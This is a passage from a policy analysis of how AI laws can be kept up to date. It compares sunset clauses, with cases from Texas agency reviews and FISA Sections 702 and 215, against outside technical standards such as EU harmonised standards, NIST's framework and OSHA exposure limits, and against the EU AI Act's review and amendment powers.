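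Alexander Hamilton made a more political argument in *Federalist 26*, defending the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He expected each new vote to make legislators justify the army in public and to give opponents a chance to raise the alarm. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. A temporary law may be easier to pass, and legislators may examine it less closely when they renew it, so a bad policy could survive through repeated renewals. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) also disputes the main benefit claimed for sunsets, concluding that they do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

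Legislators often add expiry dates for reasons unrelated to learning. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that the 2017 tax cuts were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, but would have cost $2.2 trillion without their sunsets. In 2025 Congress made most of the expiring cuts for individuals permanent.

A sunset can also be a concession to opponents. Underhill and Ayres tested this by asking 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people insured through Medicaid. They randomly varied whether the law had a sunset and whether it leaned liberal, conservative or neither. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The participants were not legislators, so the experiment is only a rough guide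 to how legislatures vote.

An expiry date has drawbacks even if legislators always renew the law. Suppose the companion-chatbot company had to spend $1 million on an age-check system for one state. Under a permanent law, it could spread the cost over ten years, at $100,000 a year. If the law might lapse after two years, the company could count on only two years of use, at $500,000 a year, so it might leave the state instead. Renewals also bring the lobbyists back, and Gersen points out that legislators can use a recurring vote to extract benefits from groups that depend on it.

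A sunset date can also fall during an unrelated political dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025, as the US federal government was shutting down over spending. Congress restored it about six weeks later, in the bill that reopened the government.

### State sunset reviews and the Texas system

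American states have long used expiry dates, but mostly for agencies rather than rules. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976. Thirty-six states eventually had one, though only 22 still used theirs by 1992.

Texas adopted its sunset system in 1977 and has kept it. A commission of five senators, five House members and two members of the public reviews about 130 agencies, usually every twelve years. Each agency first writes a report on itself. The commission's staff then examine the agency for months and publish recommendations, and the commission holds hearings and votes. The legislature receives a bill to keep the agency with changes. If no bill passes, the agency closes, with up to a year to wind up its work.

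Texas has abolished around 40 agencies and merged about 50 others since its sunset system began, and legislators have adopted roughly four-fifths of the Sunset Advisory Commission's recommendations since 2001. Texas therefore usually changes the agencies it renews. The staff work before the vote probably contributes as much to these changes as the deadline does.

The deadline has also given politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who controls the Texas Senate's agenda, held back a bill to keep the Texas Medical Board and four other licensing boards open because he wanted the House to pass bills on property taxes and on which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called a special session, which extended the boards for two years, and the bathroom bill failed. In 2019 legislators could not agree on the state plumbing board, and its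 renewal failed. The governor kept the board open with emergency powers he had invoked after a hurricane two years earlier.

The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* finds the same kind of bargaining between branches of government. It describes sunset review as a way for legislatures to limit the executive's influence over state boards, since the threat of closure makes an agency more responsive to legislators.

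Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt that used about 60 years of state data. Ten years after a state adopted sunset provisions, its real output per person was about 27%, or $9,000, higher than the study estimated it would otherwise have been. This is hard to believe, because a state that would otherwise have grown by 2% a year would have had to grow by about 4.5% a year for a decade. Other causes may explain part of the gain. Texas, for example, adopted its law between the oil price shocks of 1973 and 1979, which were good for its economy. When the researchers excluded states without a close match, the effect became much smaller, and some groups of states showed losses.

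Their more useful finding is that the gains tapered off about five years after adoption. They attribute this to early reviews clearing a backlog of weak agencies, after which the surviving agencies learned how to pass. Expiry dates on rules are closer to what people propose for AI, but only four states used them, and the evidence on them is thinner.

### Section 702: renewal, bargaining and lapse

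Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, so the agencies do not need an order for each target. They also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant.

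Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 with an end date and set a new one at each renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Congress has generally changed the law through these renewals.

| Extension passed | New end date | Changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|
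| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None of substance |
| December 2017 | January 2018 | None |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Procedures for searching Americans' data; a warrant in some criminal investigations |
| December 2023 | April 2024 | None |
| April 2024 | April 2026 | Prior approval for most FBI searches on Americans; more topics and more companies covered |
| April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | None |
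| April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None |

Two of the seven extensions changed the rules. The main provision of the last one (U.S. Congress, 2026) replaces one date with another.

Backers of the 2024 renewal point to 56 changes, according to CyberScoop. One, an update for new technology, widened the definition of companies that must help to include those with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, which could include data centres. The new definition was so broad that Congress had to exempt homes, hotels and restaurants.

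The other changes mostly responded to misuse, and some had little effect on what the FBI did. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, told Congress that the FBI never complied with the 2018 warrant rule in the six years it applied. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). But the FBI had already adopted approval procedures that Congress then wrote into the 2024 law, so the renewal cannot account for the whole drop. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to act first.

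In 2026 Congress went through almost every kind of bargaining over FISA's renewal within a few months. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal, then an 18-month one that President Trump had demanded (Michigan Public, 2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. It would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements about searches for Americans' data, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The bill would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. The Senate's Republican leader had warned that this ban would make the bill fail, and the Senate rejected it (Schmad, 2026, *Trump signs stopgap FISA extension after Senate blocks long-term renewal*).

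In the final vote, on 11 June, the House rejected a short extension of Section 702 by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans among the opponents (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to extend it while Bill Pulte, Trump's choice for acting director of national intelligence, was due to take over. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) instead blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on privacy reforms. Both disputes probably contributed to the defeat.

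The lapse did not stop the surveillance. The law lets existing court orders run until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved another year in March. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that nobody had tested this arrangement in court. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a 2008 case in which the same court decided that similar wording in a predecessor law kept earlier directives in force. Congress therefore had less reason to hurry, and the section was still lapsed on 4 December.

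Supporters of Section 702 now want to renew it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Himes expects "a very different 702" if they wait (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The law's content therefore depends partly on when Congress votes.

### Section 215: a power that never came back

Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let investigators obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or intelligence investigation. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions from then until 2019, only two of which changed the section's rules. The first change, in 2006, required investigators to show reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant and to get senior FBI approval before requesting records such as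 library loans.

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act shows the limits of scheduled review. Congress extended the section four times between 2009 and 2011 while the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013 from Edward Snowden's leaks, not from the renewal debates. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it expire for a day and then passed new limits. The deadline made the limits easier to pass, because supporters of the section needed a new law to keep it.

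In March 2020 the House passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms, but the Senate approved a 77-day extension without changes. By then House members had left town and the section had expired, according to the digital rights group EFF (2020). In May the Senate voted 80 to 16 for an amended version of the House bill, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). Trump threatened a veto, and the House never passed the amended bill. Congress has not revived the section since, although large majorities in both chambers had voted for some form of renewal.

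The lapse restored the law as it stood before 2001, when investigators could obtain business records only from transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The Department of Justice complained that this created "critical gaps" in investigations begun after the expiry. EFF pointed out that the government still had many overlapping powers. An expired AI law would also leave older law in place, such as general consumer protection rules, which might suit a new system better or worse than the expired law.

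### AI laws with an expiry date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. It required people in licensed professions, such as doctors and accountants, to disclose when clients were dealing with generative AI. Other businesses covered by the state's consumer laws had to disclose this if asked. The act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can study the technology and arrange temporary relief from state rules for companies testing new products.

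In 2025 Utah's legislators extended the act to July 2027 and narrowed it. Licensed professionals now have to disclose AI only in high-risk exchanges, such as those involving health or financial data and advice on important personal decisions. Other businesses have to disclose it only in response to a clear and unambiguous request. A company avoids penalties under these rules if its bot identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation.

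This renewal made real changes, but legislators had little evidence for them when they met in January 2025, less than nine months after the act took effect. The changes made the duties lighter and clearer but did not address new AI capabilities. Meanwhile, Utah's new office had been studying AI in mental health care, and legislators used its work in a separate law on mental health chatbots. They could have passed that law even if the original act had no expiry date.

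California's 2019 law against deceptive election deepfakes was due to expire in January 2023. In 2022, as image generators that anyone could use were spreading quickly, legislators extended it to January 2027 without rewriting the rule. California passed broader deepfake rules in 2024, well before the new deadline.

Recent federal proposals have put expiry dates on exemptions. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would give AI companies two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. The proposed bar on state laws about AI development would have lasted three years.

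### Should AI laws expire every two or three years?

Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunsets for AI laws so that a rule has to earn its renewal with evidence, though they doubt that legislators will do the necessary work. In a separate article, Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, gives the example of a rule that truck drivers must put warning triangles behind a parked truck, which makes little sense for a truck with no driver. He admits that sunsets have often disappointed in practice, because legislators renew laws without a proper evaluation and companies cannot tell whether a rule will last. He suggests setting the criteria in advance and asking law schools to evaluate the results. Senator Rick Scott once proposed that all federal laws should expire after five years, according to Dorssom (2023), in *Why Do Legislatures Use Sunset Provisions?*

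The history of surveillance law suggests that most renewals would only postpone expiry. Congress extended Sections 702 and 215 a total of fifteen times and changed the rules in four of those extensions. Those changes mostly responded to scandals and arguments about privacy, and only the wider definition of companies in 2024 clearly adapted the law to technology. Expiry reliably reopens negotiations over a law, but it brings the law into line with the facts only if somebody has gathered them beforehand, as the commission's staff do in Texas.

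Two or three years may also be too short to gather them. If Illinois's frontier law expired three years after it takes effect in January 2027, legislators would have to decide in spring 2029 whether to renew it, with only one round of audits as evidence. But even two years would be too long to wait before revisiting a number such as a compute threshold.

The more serious problem is that the AI developers subject to a safety duty may not want it renewed. Intelligence agencies badly wanted Section 702 renewed and held most of the evidence about it, so the deadline gave them a reason to disclose information and accept limits. AI developers also hold most of the evidence about a safety duty, but they would be free of the duty if the law expired. Some have endorsed frontier AI laws and might not fight a renewal, but even they could ask for lighter terms every few years. The public, which benefits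 from the duty, would have to win the same argument repeatedly.

A sunset therefore makes more sense for something companies want to keep, such as a waiver, a liability shield or a bar on state laws. A company that needs its waiver renewed has a reason to show that its product did no harm.

Drafters could create a similar incentive for duties by choosing what happens on the expiry date. Suppose a frontier law set its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations for three years, then lowered it to $10^{25}$ unless legislators acted. The duties would continue, and developers who thought the lower threshold unreasonable would have to bring evidence to the legislature before then.

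## Technical standards written outside the legislature

Even when a law lowers a threshold automatically after three years, legislators must choose the number in advance. They can avoid this by writing only the aim into the law and leaving the technical detail to specialists, who can change it without a legislative vote. The EU relies on harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Several American states instead give companies legal credit for following a framework published by a federal agency.

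### From a legal requirement to a listed standard

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants cannot tell from that word which tests to run or what score is good enough. A harmonised standard is meant to specify both. The EU has written product laws this way since 1985, putting broad requirements in the law and the details in standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

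| Step | Who acts | What happened with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Request a standard | European Commission | Request in May 2023, replaced in June 2025 |
| Draft it | A joint committee of two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC | Missed deadlines in April and August 2025 |
| Consult the public, then vote | Anyone can comment; national standards bodies vote | One standard published by October 2026 |
| Assess it | European Commission | Interim review of all the drafts in February 2025 |
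| List it in the EU's Official Journal | European Commission | None listed by February 2026 |
| Object to a listed standard | A member state or the European Parliament | Possible only after listing |

A company that follows a listed standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. A company can instead prove its compliance another way.

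The standards also determine who checks some products. A company that makes facial-recognition software can assess its own product if it has followed the standards in full. If there are no standards to follow, it has to pay an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. Hanane Taidi, who heads TIC Council, an association of independent assessors, told Euronews (2025) that many governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing those authorities.

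### Why drafting took so long

The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act more than a year before the act was final. According to the replacement request, *Standardisation request AI Act*, the original covered the proposal. The drafters therefore spent their first year working towards a text that legislators were still rewriting. The replacement gave them about two months, until August 2025.

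In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The checklist is easier to meet for physical products. A laboratory can measure both the weight at which a beam breaks and how much more often hiring software rejects women than men. Engineers broadly agree on how much weight a beam should carry, but people disagree about how large a difference in rejection rates is acceptable, and the act gives no figure.

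CEN and CENELEC could not save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 on how organisations should manage their use of AI. The Commission judged it unsuitable for the act's requirement on quality management because "risk" in the standard mostly refers to risks to an organisation's own objectives, while in the act it refers to harm to people's health, safety and rights.

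Commission officials attend the committee's meetings, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. The act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, although it was considering guidance to fill the gap.

The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the original request. The rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. In July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) had listed drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still out for public comment. The drafts on bias and data quality had not reached that stage. Even after publication, a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it.

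### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 without any harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025 with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. This took about a quarter as long as the first standard, partly because national standards bodies did not have to vote on the code.

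The code has less legal force than a standard. A developer can rely on it to show that it meets its obligations, but signing it brings no presumption of conformity, so the authorities have more freedom to decide that the developer has done too little. The act originally let the Commission approve the code by a binding decision, which would have given it general validity across the EU. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that asked, among other things, how the Commission would decide whether to use this power (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). Legislators removed the power that July, reasoning that a code with such limited legal effect did not need formal approval. The Commission can now accept a revised code with less procedure, but developers can decline to sign a new version they dislike.

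### Why the delay has a fixed end

European Union legislators postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators gave late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons.

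The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable in November 2025. Under its plan, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would start once the Commission confirmed that standards, common specifications or its own guidelines were available. Companies with stand-alone systems would then have six months to comply, and those with AI in regulated products would have twelve. The Commission also set latest possible dates in case the standards never came, and legislators later adopted those dates.

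If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards for hiring software were ready, the duties would have begun six months later, on 1 September, three months before the final date of 2 December. If it had confirmed this in September, the duties would still have begun on 2 December, because the six months would have run past the final date. The Commission's mechanism could therefore have started the duties before the final date but not after it, and legislators gave up that chance of an earlier start.

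A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states both rejected the mechanism. Several governments thought that letting the Commission trigger the duties early would create legal uncertainty, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. A Parliament spokesperson said in Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* (2026) that legislators hoped fixed dates would be clearer and more predictable. A company can budget for December 2027 more easily than for an announcement that might come at any time.

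The mechanism would also have given companies that sell high-risk systems a reason to delay the standards. These companies have experts on the drafting committee, and finishing the standards early would have started their own duties early. With a fixed date, slow drafting hurts them, because if the standards aren't ready by December 2027, they would face the duties without the presumption of conformity.

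This incentive works only if companies believe the date will hold. Legislators have now moved it once because the standards were late, and they could do so again. In February 2026 the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wanted them to pass the postponement separately and quickly because standards and guidance were missing. The consumer organisation BEUC thought the EU should make compliance easier instead of weakening consumers' rights. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time and left the act's excessive demands in place.

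The sixteen-month delay will also let more systems qualify for an exemption that continues after December 2027. If a company sells at least one copy of a hiring system before that date, it can keep selling the same system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### American states and NIST's framework

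The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance on how organisations can identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI. Several US states have given it legal weight without commissioning a new standard.

Colorado's 2024 act offered a defence to a company that found and corrected its own violation and otherwise followed a recognised framework. The act named NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, which the European Commission found unsuitable. Texas's 2025 act offers a defence to a company that discovers its violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

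Texas's protection is weaker than the EU's presumption of conformity. A European company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply from the start, while a Texan company has to raise its defence after the state has accused it. The defence may also be hard to prove. NIST wrote its framework to help organisations think about risk, so it sets no threshold for compliance, and a court would have to decide how much of it a company must follow to comply "substantially". The EU's standards are late partly because the Commission insists on the precision that NIST's framework lacks.

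Both state laws refer to the latest version of NIST's documents, so the conditions for the defence change without a vote whenever NIST revises them. Older state laws on data protection give companies time to adjust after a framework changes. Ohio's 2018 law on cybersecurity programmes allows one year, and Tennessee's privacy law allows two.

The state also gives up control over what the framework contains. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Colorado's act against discrimination had tied its defence to that framework, so a federal government that opposed the act could have changed what companies had to do to use the defence.

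Legislators can keep control by naming one edition of NIST's framework, but then they need a new bill to adopt each revision, and states could end up using different editions. Legislators in some states may have little choice but to name an edition, because courts there have ruled that a legislature cannot adopt another body's future changes in advance.

### Workplace exposure limits: a 1971 copy that stayed in place

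In 1971, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted about 400 limits on the chemicals that workers may breathe. Most came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association of specialists in workplace health. Congress had created OSHA the year before and given it two years to adopt existing standards without the usual procedure.

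The association has revised its list every year, but OSHA's copy did not change. To alter a limit, OSHA had to go through full rulemaking, including notice, public comment and proof that the change was necessary and feasible. By the late 1980s it had done so for only a few substances.

In 1989 OSHA tried to update its outdated exposure limits with a single rule covering 428 substances, which lowered 212 limits and set 164 new ones. Industry groups sued because they thought some of the limits too strict, and the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, sued because it thought others too weak. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule, holding that OSHA had to show separately for each substance that the old limit left workers at significant risk and that industry could meet the new one. OSHA returned to the 1971 limits in 1993.

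The federal limit for carbon monoxide, for example, is still 50 parts per million, averaged over an eight-hour shift. The 1989 rule would have cut it to 35, and the private association now recommends 25. California, which runs its own workplace safety programme, also uses 25. OSHA admits on its website that many of its limits are outdated and inadequate. It has replaced only a handful since 1992, and in 2012 the GAO found that a new OSHA standard took more than seven years on average.

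OSHA's limits went out of date because Congress made it easy for the agency to copy an existing list but hard to change the limits afterward. The table compares this with the two ways of using standards for AI.

| | Who revises the standard | What gives the revision legal effect | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | The Commission assesses the new edition and lists it | The listed edition keeps its presumption |
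| "Latest version" of NIST's framework | NIST | Nothing more | The existing version still supports the defence |
| US exposure limits | The private association, every year | OSHA makes a new rule and justifies each limit | The 1971 limit stays |

The EU's procedure is easier than OSHA's, since the Commission can list a new edition without making a new law. The Commission must still assess the edition first, and court rulings have made that assessment more demanding. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their drafting. The Commission then tightened its reviews, which protects people from bad standards but could also leave an old edition in force for longer.

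### Who writes the rules, and who can read them

Private standards can carry their authors' interests into law. In 1971 OSHA took most of its workplace exposure limits from a private association's list. In 1988 the researchers Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem reported that unpublished information from companies had been important in setting the association's limits for 104 substances.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, raised a similar worry about AI in July 2025, when it complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the drafting of the EU's standards. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group also objected that CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of the committee's members, the interests they represent or the minutes of their meetings.

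The group counted the committee's 143 members itself and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society, according to a summary of its report, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The two figures may not be comparable, because the questionnaire's results depend on who answered it, and a consultant with corporate clients might describe herself as independent.

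Outsiders cannot check either figure, because the committee's membership list does not show where people work. Commission staff can see only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who pass on information from meetings must not reveal one another's identity or employer without consent.

The Commission defends industry's role by saying that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. The EU also gives about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in all its standards work. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management. The trade union confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness and publishes a newsletter for outsiders. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter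 11* (2025) announced the committee's next full meeting and promised a report on it.

Access to finished standards has improved. National standards bodies sell them, so people have had to pay to read rules with legal effect. Euronews (2024) reported that the Court of Justice had overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations access to harmonised standards. The court found that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards despite their copyright.

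The Commission argues that this ruling does not cover drafts. A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it, so the Commission says that nobody has a right to see the working papers before then, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the court had not ruled on drafts either way, and asked for a meeting.

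The Commission's position is consistent, but by the time a standard becomes law, the committee has already decided how much bias to tolerate or which tests to require. Public consultation partly addresses this objection because anyone can comment on a complete draft, though it does not reveal who proposed a clause or what alternatives the committee rejected.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied in February that such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but a weak one against disclosing them, because publishing the experts' employers would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone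 would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for more transparency.

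Her suggestions are not binding, and they came after CEN and CENELEC had drafted most of the standards for high-risk systems. They could have more influence on later standards. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to request further standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product laws, and their drafters could work more openly from the start.

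## Mandated reviews and powers to amend

Standards bodies can revise the tests that hiring software must pass, but only legislation can settle whether it needs testing at all. To keep such choices current, legislators often order a review, which can take three forms. Under a duty to evaluate, an official body must report on how a law is working. Under a duty to propose, it must draft changes and send them to the legislature. Under a power to amend, it can change part of the law itself. Many laws include little beyond a duty to evaluate.

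### Who can change what in the EU's AI Act

Article 112 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the European Commission a different deadline for each part of the act.

| Part of the act | When the Commission must evaluate it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned AI practices | Every year | Parliament and the member states, by a new law |
| High-risk uses within eight listed areas, such as employment | Every year | The Commission, by delegated act |
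| The eight areas themselves | By August 2028, then every four years | Parliament and the member states |
| The act as a whole | By August 2029, then every four years | Mostly Parliament and the member states |
| Enforcement | By August 2031 | Parliament and the member states |

Under the same article, the Commission "shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals" to amend the act. The Commission decides when a proposal is necessary, so this duty binds it only once it agrees that an amendment is needed.

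*Article 7* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add a use that belongs to one of the list's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. Either kind of change can take effect only if neither Parliament nor the member states object within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

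Under the European Union's 2026 amending law, the Commission's Article 7 power to add high-risk uses runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states oppose it. But legislators postponed Article 7 along with the high-risk duties, so it does not apply until 2 December 2027. Read literally, this means the Commission cannot use the power until 20 months before the power's first term ends. The delay does little harm, since a use added earlier would carry no duties before December 2027, though companies may get less warning.

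Officials also have to weigh using a power to amend against their other work. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission ranked its possible measures under the act. The Commission prioritised a review of the compute threshold and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list.

### The first yearly check

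The first yearly check of the lists of banned and high-risk uses was due in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*, reported that the Commission had put it off because the rules for general-purpose models were more urgent. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) came out on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. It changed neither list and proposed no amendment.

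The Commission's evidence included the views of national governments, most of which saw no need for changes, and a public consultation that drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of respondents suggested new bans, and about 20% wanted changes to the high-risk list. The Commission counted respondents who skipped a question as satisfied with the current list, so the share wanting change among those who expressed a view was higher.

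The Commission also reviewed 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database compiled mostly from news reports. Almost half fell outside the act or under other EU laws. About 30%, or roughly 1,100, deserved a closer look, and two-thirds of those concerned practices that the act bans or might need to ban. A notable gap was that the existing bans did not cover systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children.

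On most other subjects the Commission concluded that it was too early to judge, because officials could not yet enforce the bans and the high-risk duties had not begun. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties without moving the review dates, so the checks due in 2026 and 2027 will also come before any company has to meet those duties. The evaluation of the eight areas, due by August 2028, was meant to draw on two years of practice and will now have eight months to draw on. The second yearly check was due in 2026, but there was no sign of it by late November.

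The first check changed nothing for the company with a companion chatbot. One member state asked whether self-help therapy bots should count as high-risk, and several respondents raised companions too. The Commission answered that its existing bans might cover the most manipulative bots, that bots which recognise emotions might already be high-risk, and that all of them must disclose that they are AI. It promised to monitor the rest. Even if the Commission wanted to list companion bots as high-risk, they do not obviously belong to any of the eight areas, and adding an area takes a new law. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, so a law that followed the 2028 evaluation at the same speed would arrive in 2031. Uuk reports that the act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts, discussed AI companions in November as a possible topic for its advice.

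### Schrepel's scoring of eight EU laws

The AI Act has more review mechanisms than most EU technology laws. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) compared it on 14 criteria with seven others from 2022 to 2024, including the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production. The criteria cover how officials monitor a law's effects, what triggers a revision, what they can revise and which bodies learn from the results.

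| Finding | Laws, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Requires some collection of data on the law's effects | About 75% |
| Requires real-time monitoring | 1, the DSA, and only for very large platforms |
| Requires reports that a computer can process | 2 |
| Defines indicators for judging when to revise | 2, the AI Act and the Chips Act |
| Qualifies the review with words like "where appropriate" | 6 |
| Lets only the Commission start a revision | 8 |

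Schrepel concludes that the EU has built ways to detect change but no automatic way to respond to it. He wants national authorities and technical bodies to be able to start a review themselves when an indicator passes a set level.

Two of his claims about the AI Act are wrong, and both make it look more rigid than it is. He writes that Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses but not remove them, although Article 7(3) also allows removal. He also writes that under Article 112 the Commission "may" propose revisions, but the wording is "shall, if necessary". The second error matters less, because the Commission still decides whether a revision is necessary.

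His criticism that yearly checks are far too slow is also doubtful. The first check changed nothing because it was late and because nobody had yet applied most of the rules. A monthly check would have had the same problem. His finding that only the Commission can start a revision is stronger. The AI Board, which represents the member states, can recommend changes, and Parliament can ask for a proposal, but neither can make the Commission write one. The Commission loses this monopoly once it proposes a bill, because legislators can then add to it.

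### The ban on "nudifier" systems

Legislators did that in 2026. Early that year, xAI's chatbot Grok drew a public outcry after users prompted it to produce sexualised images of real women and children. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus contained no ban on such systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). In March the member states and Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions. That month the Commission told a member of Parliament that existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*).

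Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban to the Grok scandal. The Commission's yearly check, which identified the same gap, came out 13 days after the agreement. Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about nine months after legislators first proposed it.

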